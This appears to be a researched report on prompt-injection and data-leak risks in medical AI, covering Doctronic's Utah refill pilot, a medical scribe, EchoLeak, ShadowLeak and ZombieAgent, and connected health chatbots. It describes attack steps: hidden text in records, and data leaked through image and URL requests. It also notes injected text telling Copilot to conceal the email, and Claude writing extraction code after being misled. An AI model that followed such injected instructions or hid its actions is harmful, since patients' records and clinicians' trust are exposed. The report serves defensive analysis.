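Doctronic and the state have the stronger case about the Utah pilot. In MedCity News's *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic co-CEO Matt Pavelle said the renewal system is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested. He said it identifies medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside clinical databases, and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

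The agreement supports Pavelle on the rules. OxyContin is a controlled substance, and tripling a dose would change the treatment plan, so the pilot forbids both. Written rules don't prove that the software enforces them, but the state has also looked at the safeguards. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs and concludes that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That conclusion does not establish safety against attackers.

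Pavelle also argues that generated text cannot authorise a prescription. He said a researcher might get the chatbot to generate text promising a drug, but this would not change the code that controls renewals. This is a good answer for the pilot, where fixed limits outside the model apply regardless of the model's output.

This answer is weaker for the public service, where the text goes to someone who can prescribe. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it, but that physician is the person the false note would mislead. Doctronic excludes controlled drugs from all its programs, so the note could not have led to an OxyContin prescription there. That exclusion would not stop a note that gave a false dose of an ordinary medicine or a false reason for taking it. Mindgard says its method would work with any medicine, though it demonstrated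 only a few examples.

The two sides also differ on how long the effect lasts. Pavelle described the result as unsafe text generated "during a single session", which is inconsistent with Mindgard's account of the stored note. He did not address how the company stores notes in his replies to Axios and MedCity News.

The pilot's fixed limits would not stop the AI from renewing a permitted drug at the correct dose for a patient who should no longer take it. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, that pharmacy data may still list a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped it, and may lack recent test results and allergies. The AI so depends partly on the patient's answers. A patient could lie in those answers, as they could to a human doctor, but text injected into an answer or the photograph of the bottle might also change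 how the AI weighs the case. Mindgard's tests provide no evidence on whether it would.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and the physicians who review the pilot's renewals work for Doctronic.

### Would a doctor notice?

Mindgard's finding is mostly an embarrassment for Doctronic if physicians reliably catch false advice in a summary, but if they often accept it, physician review is a much weaker safeguard than the company suggests.

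Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports how 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, used it. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

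The assistant helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The results were less encouraging when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong:

| Physician's view of the sources | AI right, physician wrong: switched to the correct answer | AI wrong, physician right: gave up the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
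| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always resisted it. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, 65% gave up a correct answer, but the number of cases is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 83%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random. Questions where a source seemed to support the wrong answer may have been harder, which would account for part of the difference.

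The assistant made the errors in this experiment itself. A falsehood planted by an attacker could be more convincing, because the attacker can invent a source that fits it exactly. It could also be easier to spot. A doctor who often prescribes opioids would probably recognize 30 mg of OxyContin every 12 hours as false advice.

The physicians in the study committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's, whereas a Doctronic physician receives the summary before meeting the patient and may have no earlier opinion to compare it with. But a physician on a video call can question the patient, which the physicians in the study could not do.

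An older experiment did use deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
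|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after receiving bad advice. The task was to judge images, though, and many doctors would find a wrong drug dose easier to check than a wrong mammogram rating.

In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the level reached without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians, but that biased answers removed much of the benefit. Specialists did not improve with the model.

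These experiments make it unsafe to assume that the doctor would notice false advice in a SOAP note, especially if the advice is plausible and seems to have a source. However, none of them tested doctors with a false note before a telehealth visit.

### The physicians' reviews in Utah

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

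The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. This caution is reassuring at this stage, and Doctronic says it can adjust the AI to approve more of these requests.

A high agreement rate could mean that the AI is usually right, or that reviewers tend to trust it. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a related objection in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The published figures also describe ordinary requests, with no reported test of deliberately false information. Adding cases with known errors to the review queue would show more directly how many errors reviewers catch.

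### Disclosure and later changes

Mindgard found the weaknesses on January 9, 2026, and contacted Doctronic on January 23. An employee replied that day. Mindgard sent a document describing the findings, and she passed it to an internal team. Doctronic's support system closed the request on January 25. Two days later, Mindgard wrote that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. The system closed the request again on January 29. Mindgard published its report 39 days after first contacting Doctronic.

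Researchers told Axios at the time that the flaws persisted. Pavelle responded that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and does its own adversarial testing. He did not mention a fix for the public chatbot or the stored notes in his replies to Axios and MedCity News.

In a separate dispute over medical oversight, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20 calling for the pilot's suspension. The state refused the next day, arguing in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it will not apply to the later ones.

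Utah has since tightened some of the terms. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding screening questions and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the state reports that one drug has been removed from the formulary and that an independent evaluation is under way. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the lack of plans for such an evaluation.

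In early July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would miss most individual errors, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

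Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and hopes to add more drugs in Utah once it has shown that the system is safe. Utah also has a renewal agreement with another company, Legion Health, according to Drug Topics (2026). The slides mention about 40 proposals for new healthcare pilots.

One proposed improvement could make injection easier. In the May memorandum, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share health records from other providers, or else have a free telehealth visit. Those records could show a stopped medicine or an allergy that is missing from the pharmacy data. They could also add discharge summaries and specialists' letters to a system that now relies mainly on a photograph, pharmacy data and the patient's answers. The memorandum discusses the medical value of the records and the patients who might lose access if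 sharing were compulsory, but not the possibility that the records contain injected text.

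## A medical scribe that could leak records through an imported document

Scribes, another kind of clinical AI, listen to consultations and draft doctors' notes. They already receive records from other providers. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), a case study by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how hidden text in such a record could have caused a widely used scribe to reveal passwords and transcripts of other patients' visits. HiddenLayer did not name the product, and nobody appears to have confirmed its account. The evidence is much better for EchoLeak, a related flaw in Microsoft's office assistant.

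### What a scribe reads

A medical scribe transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript, often in a layout the doctor has chosen. The doctor checks the draft and files it in the electronic health record.

The conversation rarely contains everything that belongs in the note. A cardiologist seeing a new patient may want to include scan results from another hospital or the medicines listed in a family doctor's letter. Many scribes therefore let the clinician add documents. The model reads these along with the transcript, so its context includes text written by people who took no part in the conversation.

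The usual safeguard is for the doctor to read the draft. newsGP's *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries* advises doctors to read all of the scribe's output, with special attention to medicines, doses, and left and right. This is sensible, although Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribes can make mistakes that are hard to detect. Reviewing the note offers little protection against a leak, because the software can send out private data even when every line of the note is accurate.

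### From a letter to the vendor's passwords

In autumn 2025, a HiddenLayer researcher noticed their doctor using the scribe during an appointment. The company's research team then examined the product and says it found a complete line of attack within two hours. HiddenLayer says the scribe operated in several countries and documented visits for more than two million patients a week. The vendor held the usual privacy and security certifications, but according to HiddenLayer, none of them requires protection against injection.

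The attack depends on each part of the system trusting the one before it:

1. A clinician imports a record from outside, in which someone has hidden text. The scribe passes the whole document to the model, including parts the clinician cannot see.
2. The model follows the hidden text. The system prompt is too weak to prevent this, and no filter looks for injected instructions.
3. A separate program turns the model's output into PDF documents. It trusts that output completely, so the attacker can use the model to control what the program does.
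4. The PDF program can read the server's internal files and settings, which contain passwords and access keys. HiddenLayer says that these exposed the vendor's databases, its connections to hospitals' record systems, and the previous two weeks of transcripts.
5. The stolen data leaves inside a PDF that looks normal, or over a connection to an outside server.

At two million visits a week, two weeks of transcripts would cover about four million conversations, so a letter about one patient could in principle have exposed millions of other patients.

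### The ordinary flaw and what the injection added

The PDF program's weakness, which HiddenLayer calls the "root cause", was an ordinary software flaw. Software that builds documents from users' text had such flaws long before anyone connected it to a language model.

Because of the injection, someone who had never used the product could exploit that flaw by writing a letter that a clinician later imported. Otherwise, an attacker would have needed another way to get text into the PDF program, such as an account with the scribe.

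Fixing only one of the two problems would still leave a risk. Hidden text could not reach the passwords if the vendor repaired the PDF program, but it could still falsify a patient's note. If the model reliably ignored hidden text, a letter could no longer trigger the leak, but a dishonest customer still might. HiddenLayer recommends fixing both problems and keeping passwords away from any component the AI can influence.

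The PDF program had access to other patients' records, and as HiddenLayer describes it, the attack does not require the model itself to read them. A developer who applied the three conditions for data theft only to the model might therefore have thought this scribe fairly safe. Developers need to consider every program that acts on the model's output. If a stranger's letter can influence that output, those programs should treat the output as cautiously as text from the stranger.

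### How much of the account to believe

HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the story. Its *Secure AI for Patient Care and Clinical Innovation* advertises the AI security it sells to hospitals and other providers, and the case study ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. HiddenLayer also urges regulators to require protection for AI models while they are running, which would create demand for products like its own.

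Two things count in HiddenLayer's favour. Its research has led to the disclosure of more than 50 catalogued vulnerabilities, by its own count in *Advancing the Science of AI Security*. It also puts most of the blame on the PDF program, even though better protection for the model would not fix that program.

It is harder to tell what the researchers actually did. HiddenLayer says they "identified a complete attack chain", but it describes most of the steps as things attackers do or could do. The list of exposed credentials names particular payment, database and AI services, which suggests that the researchers saw at least the server's settings. HiddenLayer does not say whether anyone used the credentials to open patients' transcripts. The title calls the case a "breach", but the text reports no theft by an attacker.

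Some of the claims would also be hard for an outsider to check. HiddenLayer says the product had no alerts and no monitoring of the AI's behaviour. Its researchers could tell that nothing stopped them, but they might not have known if an alert had reached the vendor's staff.

The case study does not say whether the vendor agreed to the test, when it learned of the flaw, how it replied or whether it fixed anything. Six to nine months passed before publication, which would have been enough time for a private warning and a repair. Nobody appears to have published independent confirmation, a vendor statement or notice of a fix, but because the vendor is anonymous, it could have announced a repair without anyone connecting it to this case. Clinics also cannot tell whether they were using the affected product, and the clues in the case study are too weak to justify naming a product.

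The account therefore plausibly describes how a scribe can fail, but it is weak evidence that an attacker obtained any patient's records.

### EchoLeak, a flaw the vendor confirmed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can read the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak this material. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, they had spent about three months studying how Copilot worked.

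*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in detail, drawing mainly on Aim's account. The attacker needs no access to Copilot and only has to send an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, retrieval adds the email to the context along with internal files. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private data in the address of a picture, and the data leaks when the app displaying the answer loads the picture.

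This is a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open a link or attachment. In Reddy and Gujral's account, though, the victim has to use Copilot at some point after the email arrives.

The attack got past three defenses Microsoft had in place against such attacks: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved servers from which the app could load pictures.

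In both the scribe and Copilot cases, other software trusted the model's output. The scribe's PDF program had access to the secrets, whereas Copilot itself could already read the private data, which could then leak through the app that displayed its answer. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison writes that a dozen products had already had similar flaws that leaked data when the user clicked a link.

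Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a long-standing category of software weakness, according to the official record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) defines this weakness as a product using outside input to build a command or record without neutralising the parts that could change how the next program interprets it. SQL injection belongs to the same broad category.

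Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw in its product at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both considered the potential loss of confidentiality high. Microsoft, unlike the database, also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter data.

The repair took about five months, which Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman was very slow. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the work that month on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim waited until June 11 to publish. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. It has an interest in saying so, but it also runs the servers and is in the best position to know. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.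 Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product, and they too report no evidence of attacks on customers.

### What such a flaw would mean for a medical practice

Armitage (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks*, discusses EchoLeak from a British GP's perspective. He warns that a successful attack on an AI agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database, including mental health records and safeguarding information about children and adults at risk of abuse.

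That could happen with the kind of agent he describes, which has access to the health record, reads incoming letters, arranges tests and books appointments. EchoLeak would have exposed only what one employee could open through Copilot. In a medical practice, this might still include a shared inbox of hospital letters, a spreadsheet of patients due for review, or emails about a child at risk. A secretary who handles everyone's correspondence could expose more patients than a doctor who opens only a few files.

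A practice would also struggle to prevent the attack on its own, because it has to accept emails from patients, pharmacies, hospitals and unknown senders. Training staff not to click on suspicious links would not help, because the attack does not require a click. The attack also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have little reason to report anything, and the practice might never learn whose letters had leaked.

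Such flaws now matter to many more health workers. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* (2026) announced that 505,000 clinicians and support staff were due to get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot by October. Expected uses include drafting letters to patients and helping ward clerks with discharges. An earlier trial with more than 30,000 workers found that the assistant could save each an average of 43 minutes a day, so the security risk has to be weighed against a large potential benefit.

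Individual NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, will also be able to build their own agents. Microsoft (2026) says its management software will ensure these agents are "fully secure". No vendor can safely promise that, and researchers kept finding new flaws in Copilot itself in 2026. One of them, SearchLeak, let attackers steal emails and login codes using specially written web addresses (OECD, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, 2026). Attacks using another flaw also began with a web address and could take data from connected apps (OECD, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, 2026). Microsoft patched both.

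A third finding is closer to the scribe case. Rubrik Zero Labs' *PhantomKeyStrokes* reports that hidden text in an uploaded Word document could make a popular AI assistant run an attacker's code. In SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), an interview that Rubrik sponsored, the head of the research team says the team broke out of Copilot's restricted environment and reached the Microsoft systems behind it, potentially exposing customers' stored files. Microsoft has since patched this flaw too. Rubrik also sells AI security products, and its work does not confirm HiddenLayer's account of the scribe. It does make that account more plausible, because here too an ordinary-looking document could lead a model to give the document's author access to systems they had no right to reach.

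## Consumer chatbots connected to medical records

Patients can now give a general-purpose chatbot their medical records without a clinic choosing or checking the software. The main example is ChatGPT. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask it about health. In January 2026, OpenAI kept linked health data in a separate part of the product. By the end of the year, ChatGPT could use that data in almost any conversation, including ones in which it was also reading emails and web pages written by strangers.

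### What people can link

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, initially for a limited group of users (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On July 23, it opened the feature to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, the feature reached Android phones, the desktop app and "dots", agents that keep working between conversations (Faisal, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, 2026). Anthropic also announced similar connections to medical records in January, for paying US users of its assistant Claude.

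According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, users can connect ChatGPT to the patient portals of many US hospital systems, the primary care company One Medical, the testing company Function Health, and the health data on their phones. Phone data can include sleep and exercise measurements from a watch or ring. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists test results, prescriptions and vital signs. A linked record can hold anything in the provider's file, including letters and notes that other people wrote.

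Linking records could make the advice safer. If the woman awaiting a hip operation linked her hospital portal, ChatGPT could compare the referral letter with a record that still lists her penicillin allergy. But OpenAI warns users that linked records may be out of date, for example by listing a medicine the patient has stopped taking. A model could therefore reasonably accept a letter that claims to correct the record.

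ChatGPT can update its own list of the user's conditions, medicines and family history when the user asks it to in a conversation, and it shows a confirmation after saving the change. It cannot change the hospital's files or the data on the phone. If injected text triggered an update to the list, the false entry could affect later answers, much like the stored note in Doctronic's chatbot. OpenAI does not describe a check for that case.

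### The end of the separate space

In the first version, Health had its own chats, files and memory. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* said that health information would "never flow back" into the main chats. Outside apps were off by default and needed new permission to work in Health, even if the user had already connected them elsewhere.

This protected against some kinds of theft. An instruction hidden in an email that ChatGPT read during an ordinary chat could not expose the medical records, even if the model followed it.

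The separation worked in only one direction, though. Health could use context from the main chats when that seemed helpful, so a false claim from an ordinary conversation might still have affected medical advice. Health also supported web search and uploaded files, so the separate space could contain both private records and a stranger's text. An app that the user had switched on could receive relevant parts of the conversation.

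Among users with access to ChatGPT's separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, and OpenAI concluded that the separate space added an unnecessary step. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use linked health data in any conversation, so it can take a user's allergy into account when recommending a restaurant.

At first, ChatGPT asked permission each time unless the user chose to always allow access. According to an early November version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the default became looser in September 2026. New connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins (the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services), which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions".

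OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines four levels:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts and carries a warning of elevated risk.

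The order of the levels suggests that OpenAI counts reading medical records as low-risk, since the default is above the level that already allows reading, but OpenAI does not say so outright. A user who keeps the default may therefore see no prompt when ChatGPT consults the records during a conversation about something else.

ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced medical records, but it can create them from conversations that use those records. A diagnosis discussed in one chat may therefore appear in a later one without ChatGPT opening the record again. When a user disconnects a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days, but the old conversations remain until the user deletes them. To keep health conversations more separate, users can put them in a project with its own memory.

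OpenAI has also loosened a promise about training. In early November, it still promised not to train its main models on any conversation that used linked health data, whatever the user's settings. Its November 19 notice still excludes the synced data itself, but allows training on conversations that refer to it if the user's settings permit. These promises cover only OpenAI's own use of the data, not what an outsider can get the model to do.

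### Thefts from connected inboxes

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* notes that researchers have repeatedly taken data from a linked inbox with a single hidden instruction. Two of the best-known demonstrations, both against ChatGPT, came from the security company Radware.

In September 2025, Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources to write a report. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to a user whose ChatGPT account was connected to Gmail. When the user later asked Deep Research to go through the inbox, it read the instructions, collected personal details from other emails and sent them to the attacker's website. As with EchoLeak, the victim did not have to click anything, but this time the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, where an employer's security software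 could not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published the attack.

Radware's second attack, ZombieAgent, got around a later OpenAI defence that stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened. Radware supplied a set of finished addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT could leak private data by opening them in the order that spelled it out. Radware also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory to make the attack continue in later conversations. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025, and Radware published the details in January 2026.

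Neither attack involved ChatGPT Health, and both flaws have been fixed, so they don't show that anyone can steal medical records from ChatGPT today. They are still relevant because linking medical records gives the same kind of assistant another source of private data. It is also discouraging that after OpenAI closed one way of putting data into a web address, the company that had found it discovered another within months.

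OpenAI says it runs dedicated exercises in which testers attack the safeguards around linked health data, and that it uses the findings to improve those safeguards. It does not give the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the attacks succeed.

### Which routes the current design leaves open

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the chatbot has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. ChatGPT with linked medical records can meet all three conditions, depending on what else the user has connected and switched on.

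| Feature | What it contributes to a theft | Published protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked records and phone data | Private data | The user chooses what to link and can require approval for each use | The default probably allows reading without a prompt |
| Memories and old chats | Private data | Memory can be off or confined to a project | Health facts from one conversation can reach another |
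| Web pages, uploads, emails and notes in the record | Untrusted content | General defences against injection | Useful sources can contain injected text |
| Web requests and pictures | A way out | Approval for certain links; stricter limits in an optional mode | The stricter limits are off unless the user chooses them |
| Other plugins, such as email | A way out | A check that sharing matches the request, sometimes with confirmation | The check can make mistakes |
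| Dots | Potentially all three | The user sets what the dot may do alone | A dot can act while the user is away |

The check on plugins is the protection most specific to health data. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose linked health information, additional safeguards check whether the action fits the user's request. OpenAI's example of such an action is sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's exercise data. If the user had asked only for a summary of her inbox, an injected instruction to email her medical history to a stranger would not fit that request, and the check should catch it.

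The check is more difficult when the user wants to share some information. Suppose she asks ChatGPT to fill in a new clinic's registration form, and someone has altered the form to request her psychiatric history as well. Sending health information to the clinic matches her request, so the check would have to determine how much the clinic needs. A confirmation prompt would help if it showed exactly what ChatGPT was about to send and she read it carefully.

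OpenAI describes this check only for actions in other plugins. Data can also leave through an ordinary web request, as it did in both Radware attacks. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes a more general defence, in which ChatGPT asks the user to approve certain links before visiting them.

OpenAI made Lockdown Mode, a stronger protection, available to personal accounts in June 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Browsing therefore cannot send data to an attacker's web address. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode also turns off agent mode, Deep Research, image retrieval and file downloads.

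This limit is fixed, so it does not depend on the model detecting an attack. But the user loses many useful features, and OpenAI says most people do not need it. It also leaves the injected text in place, so a false claim in an uploaded letter could still lead to wrong advice.

The January design blocked ordinary chats from opening the health data. The current design relies more on permissions and on checks when data is shared. This may make little difference for someone who connects only a hospital portal and asks about blood tests. The risk is greater for someone who has also connected an inbox. OpenAI made that easier in October by adding iCloud Mail for users on every plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

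### Suggestions that nobody asked for

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak worked only after the user asked the assistant for something. Newer assistants can act without a request. ChatGPT may send an update when a new medical record arrives or when it detects a trend in the user's phone data. If a hospital added the letter with the false sentence about penicillin to the woman's portal, ChatGPT could tell her, without being asked, that tests had ruled out her allergy.

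Since late September, events in some connected apps can also start a task. The user describes what ChatGPT should watch for, and OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* gives the example of new messages in a Slack channel, a shared chat used at work. Anyone who can post in that channel can therefore send the assistant text whenever they choose. Dots have their own cloud computer, and some paying users began receiving text messages from them in October. According to Faisal, they can also use linked health data for reminders and suggestions.

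A company might try to influence those suggestions without stealing anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that make recommendations without being asked each time. The attacker provides one product or service. It controls only the text attached to its own product, knows nothing about the user, and cannot change the product's factual description or the agent's permissions.

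The injected text contained general instructions to keep the provider's product at the centre of the comparison, connect the product to whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer further help with it, such as a setup checklist. The provider could reuse the same text for every user because the agent filled in the personal details.

The researchers built 144 test cases from consumer, travel, software and office decisions. In each, the user had requirements and chose among three options. The provider's option always met the core requirements. It was the strongest choice in a third of the cases, competitive in another third and weaker in the rest. GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three different agent systems, and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played the user. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option.

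| Agent system | Average rise in choices of the provider's option |
|---|---|
| PARE | 77.4 percentage points |
| TGL | 47.0 percentage points |
| ProPerSim | 33.7 percentage points |

The injected text increased these choices in all 18 combinations of agent system and simulated user. In PARE, the average increase was about 111 of the 144 decisions. The increase in TGL was smaller, which may be partly because that system is designed to stay silent in some cases, and these count as no choice.

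In a further test, correctly linking the product to the user's situation mattered more than adding detail to the proposal. In longer conversations, the provider's goal could keep shaping the agent's replies even after the user objected.

Language models played all the users, so these figures don't measure how many real people would follow such advice. A person with money at stake might be harder to persuade. The provider's option was the best available in a third of cases, so some of the changed decisions were good ones, but those cases cannot account for the entire 77-point gain.

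None of the test cases concerned health. The closest medical parallel is Lee and colleagues' experiment with red ginseng, but there the attacker had to tailor the text to the patient. An agent with access to a watch's sleep data could do that tailoring for a supplement seller who knew nothing about the user. It could accurately describe her bad nights last week and offer a nightly reminder to take the capsules.

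Wang and colleagues excluded products that clearly conflicted with the user's core requirements, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent would promote a medicine that is dangerous for the user. The more likely harm is that people buy things they don't need, or try a supplement while a condition that needs a doctor goes untreated.

The seller benefits from the private information without receiving it, so blocking every way to send data out would not prevent this. OpenAI's promise not to target advertisements with synced health data does not cover it either, because the seller would not place an advertisement with OpenAI. The assistant would do the targeting itself after reading the seller's page.

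### A chatbot that leaked without an injection

Some health chatbots expose private conversations through ordinary website flaws. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot that used eight selected documents to answer patients' questions about a disease. They did not name the chatbot or the disease.

The researchers first connected Claude Opus 4.6 to a browser and falsely told it that they had built the chatbot and wanted to test it. Claude tried several ways of getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, such as asking for a translation or a poem about its purpose. The chatbot mostly deflected these requests, so it looked fairly secure from its answers alone.

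The system prompt was visible anyway, because each time a visitor asked a question, the website sent the prompt and other internal settings through the visitor's browser, where the standard developer tools could display them. The settings included the address and access key of the database that held the documents. The researchers confirmed each finding by hand with those tools, without logging in.

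They could also retrieve the 1,000 most recent conversations, with the full questions, answers and times. The records contained no direct identifiers such as names, but patients' questions can reveal a lot about their health. According to its published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories.

The two kinds of flaw differ in whether a model that never follows injected text would prevent the leak. Such a model would stop ShadowLeak, but this chatbot would still have handed over the conversations, because its server gave them to any visitor who requested them, without involving the model. Web developers already know the remedies, which are to keep settings and keys on the server and to require authorisation before releasing stored conversations.

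ShadowLeak took data from one person's connected account at a time, while the chatbot's flaw exposed months of questions from many patients and carers at once. A developer who tested only for prompt injection would have missed the chatbot's flaw.

Claude did not refuse any of the requests, including one for code to extract the conversations, so finding such a flaw may now take little expertise. Madrid-García and Rujas reported the problems to the developers in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline for repairs. They had only read data and did not test whether a visitor could also change the eight documents. If so, an attacker could have used the website flaw to plant false medical guidance for every patient who used the chatbot.

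## Designing clinical AI so that injected text can do less

A developer can fix a website flaw like the one that exposed those patients' questions, but no known fix makes a language model ignore every injected instruction. Training has made models much less likely to follow these instructions. When a model still follows one, the possible harm depends on the software around the model.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

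OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections, to train and test its models. In the indirect test, outside material contains instructions meant to make an agent go beyond what the user asked for. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table adds figures for two other models, taken from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

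| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Successes per 10,000 hostile documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 3.77% | 377 |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | 2.87% | 287 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0.21% | 21 |

In the direct test, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, all three models resisted about 99.95% of attacks or more.

The last column of the table is not a forecast, because most letters that reach a hospital are harmless. TechRepublic also points out that these rates do not give the probability of a real breach. But attackers can choose how many hostile letters to send, and even a failure rate of 0.5% would let 50 out of 10,000 succeed. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, an attacker who sent 330 letters would have about an even chance of at least one success, if the outcomes were independent (0.9979³³⁰ ≈ 0.5).

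A second test accounts for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, which builds tools for testing AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected injections on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The injections were meant to cause harmful actions such as stealing data or moving money. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed at least once an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist than those in the first test. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, so OpenAI is not the only developer making progress.

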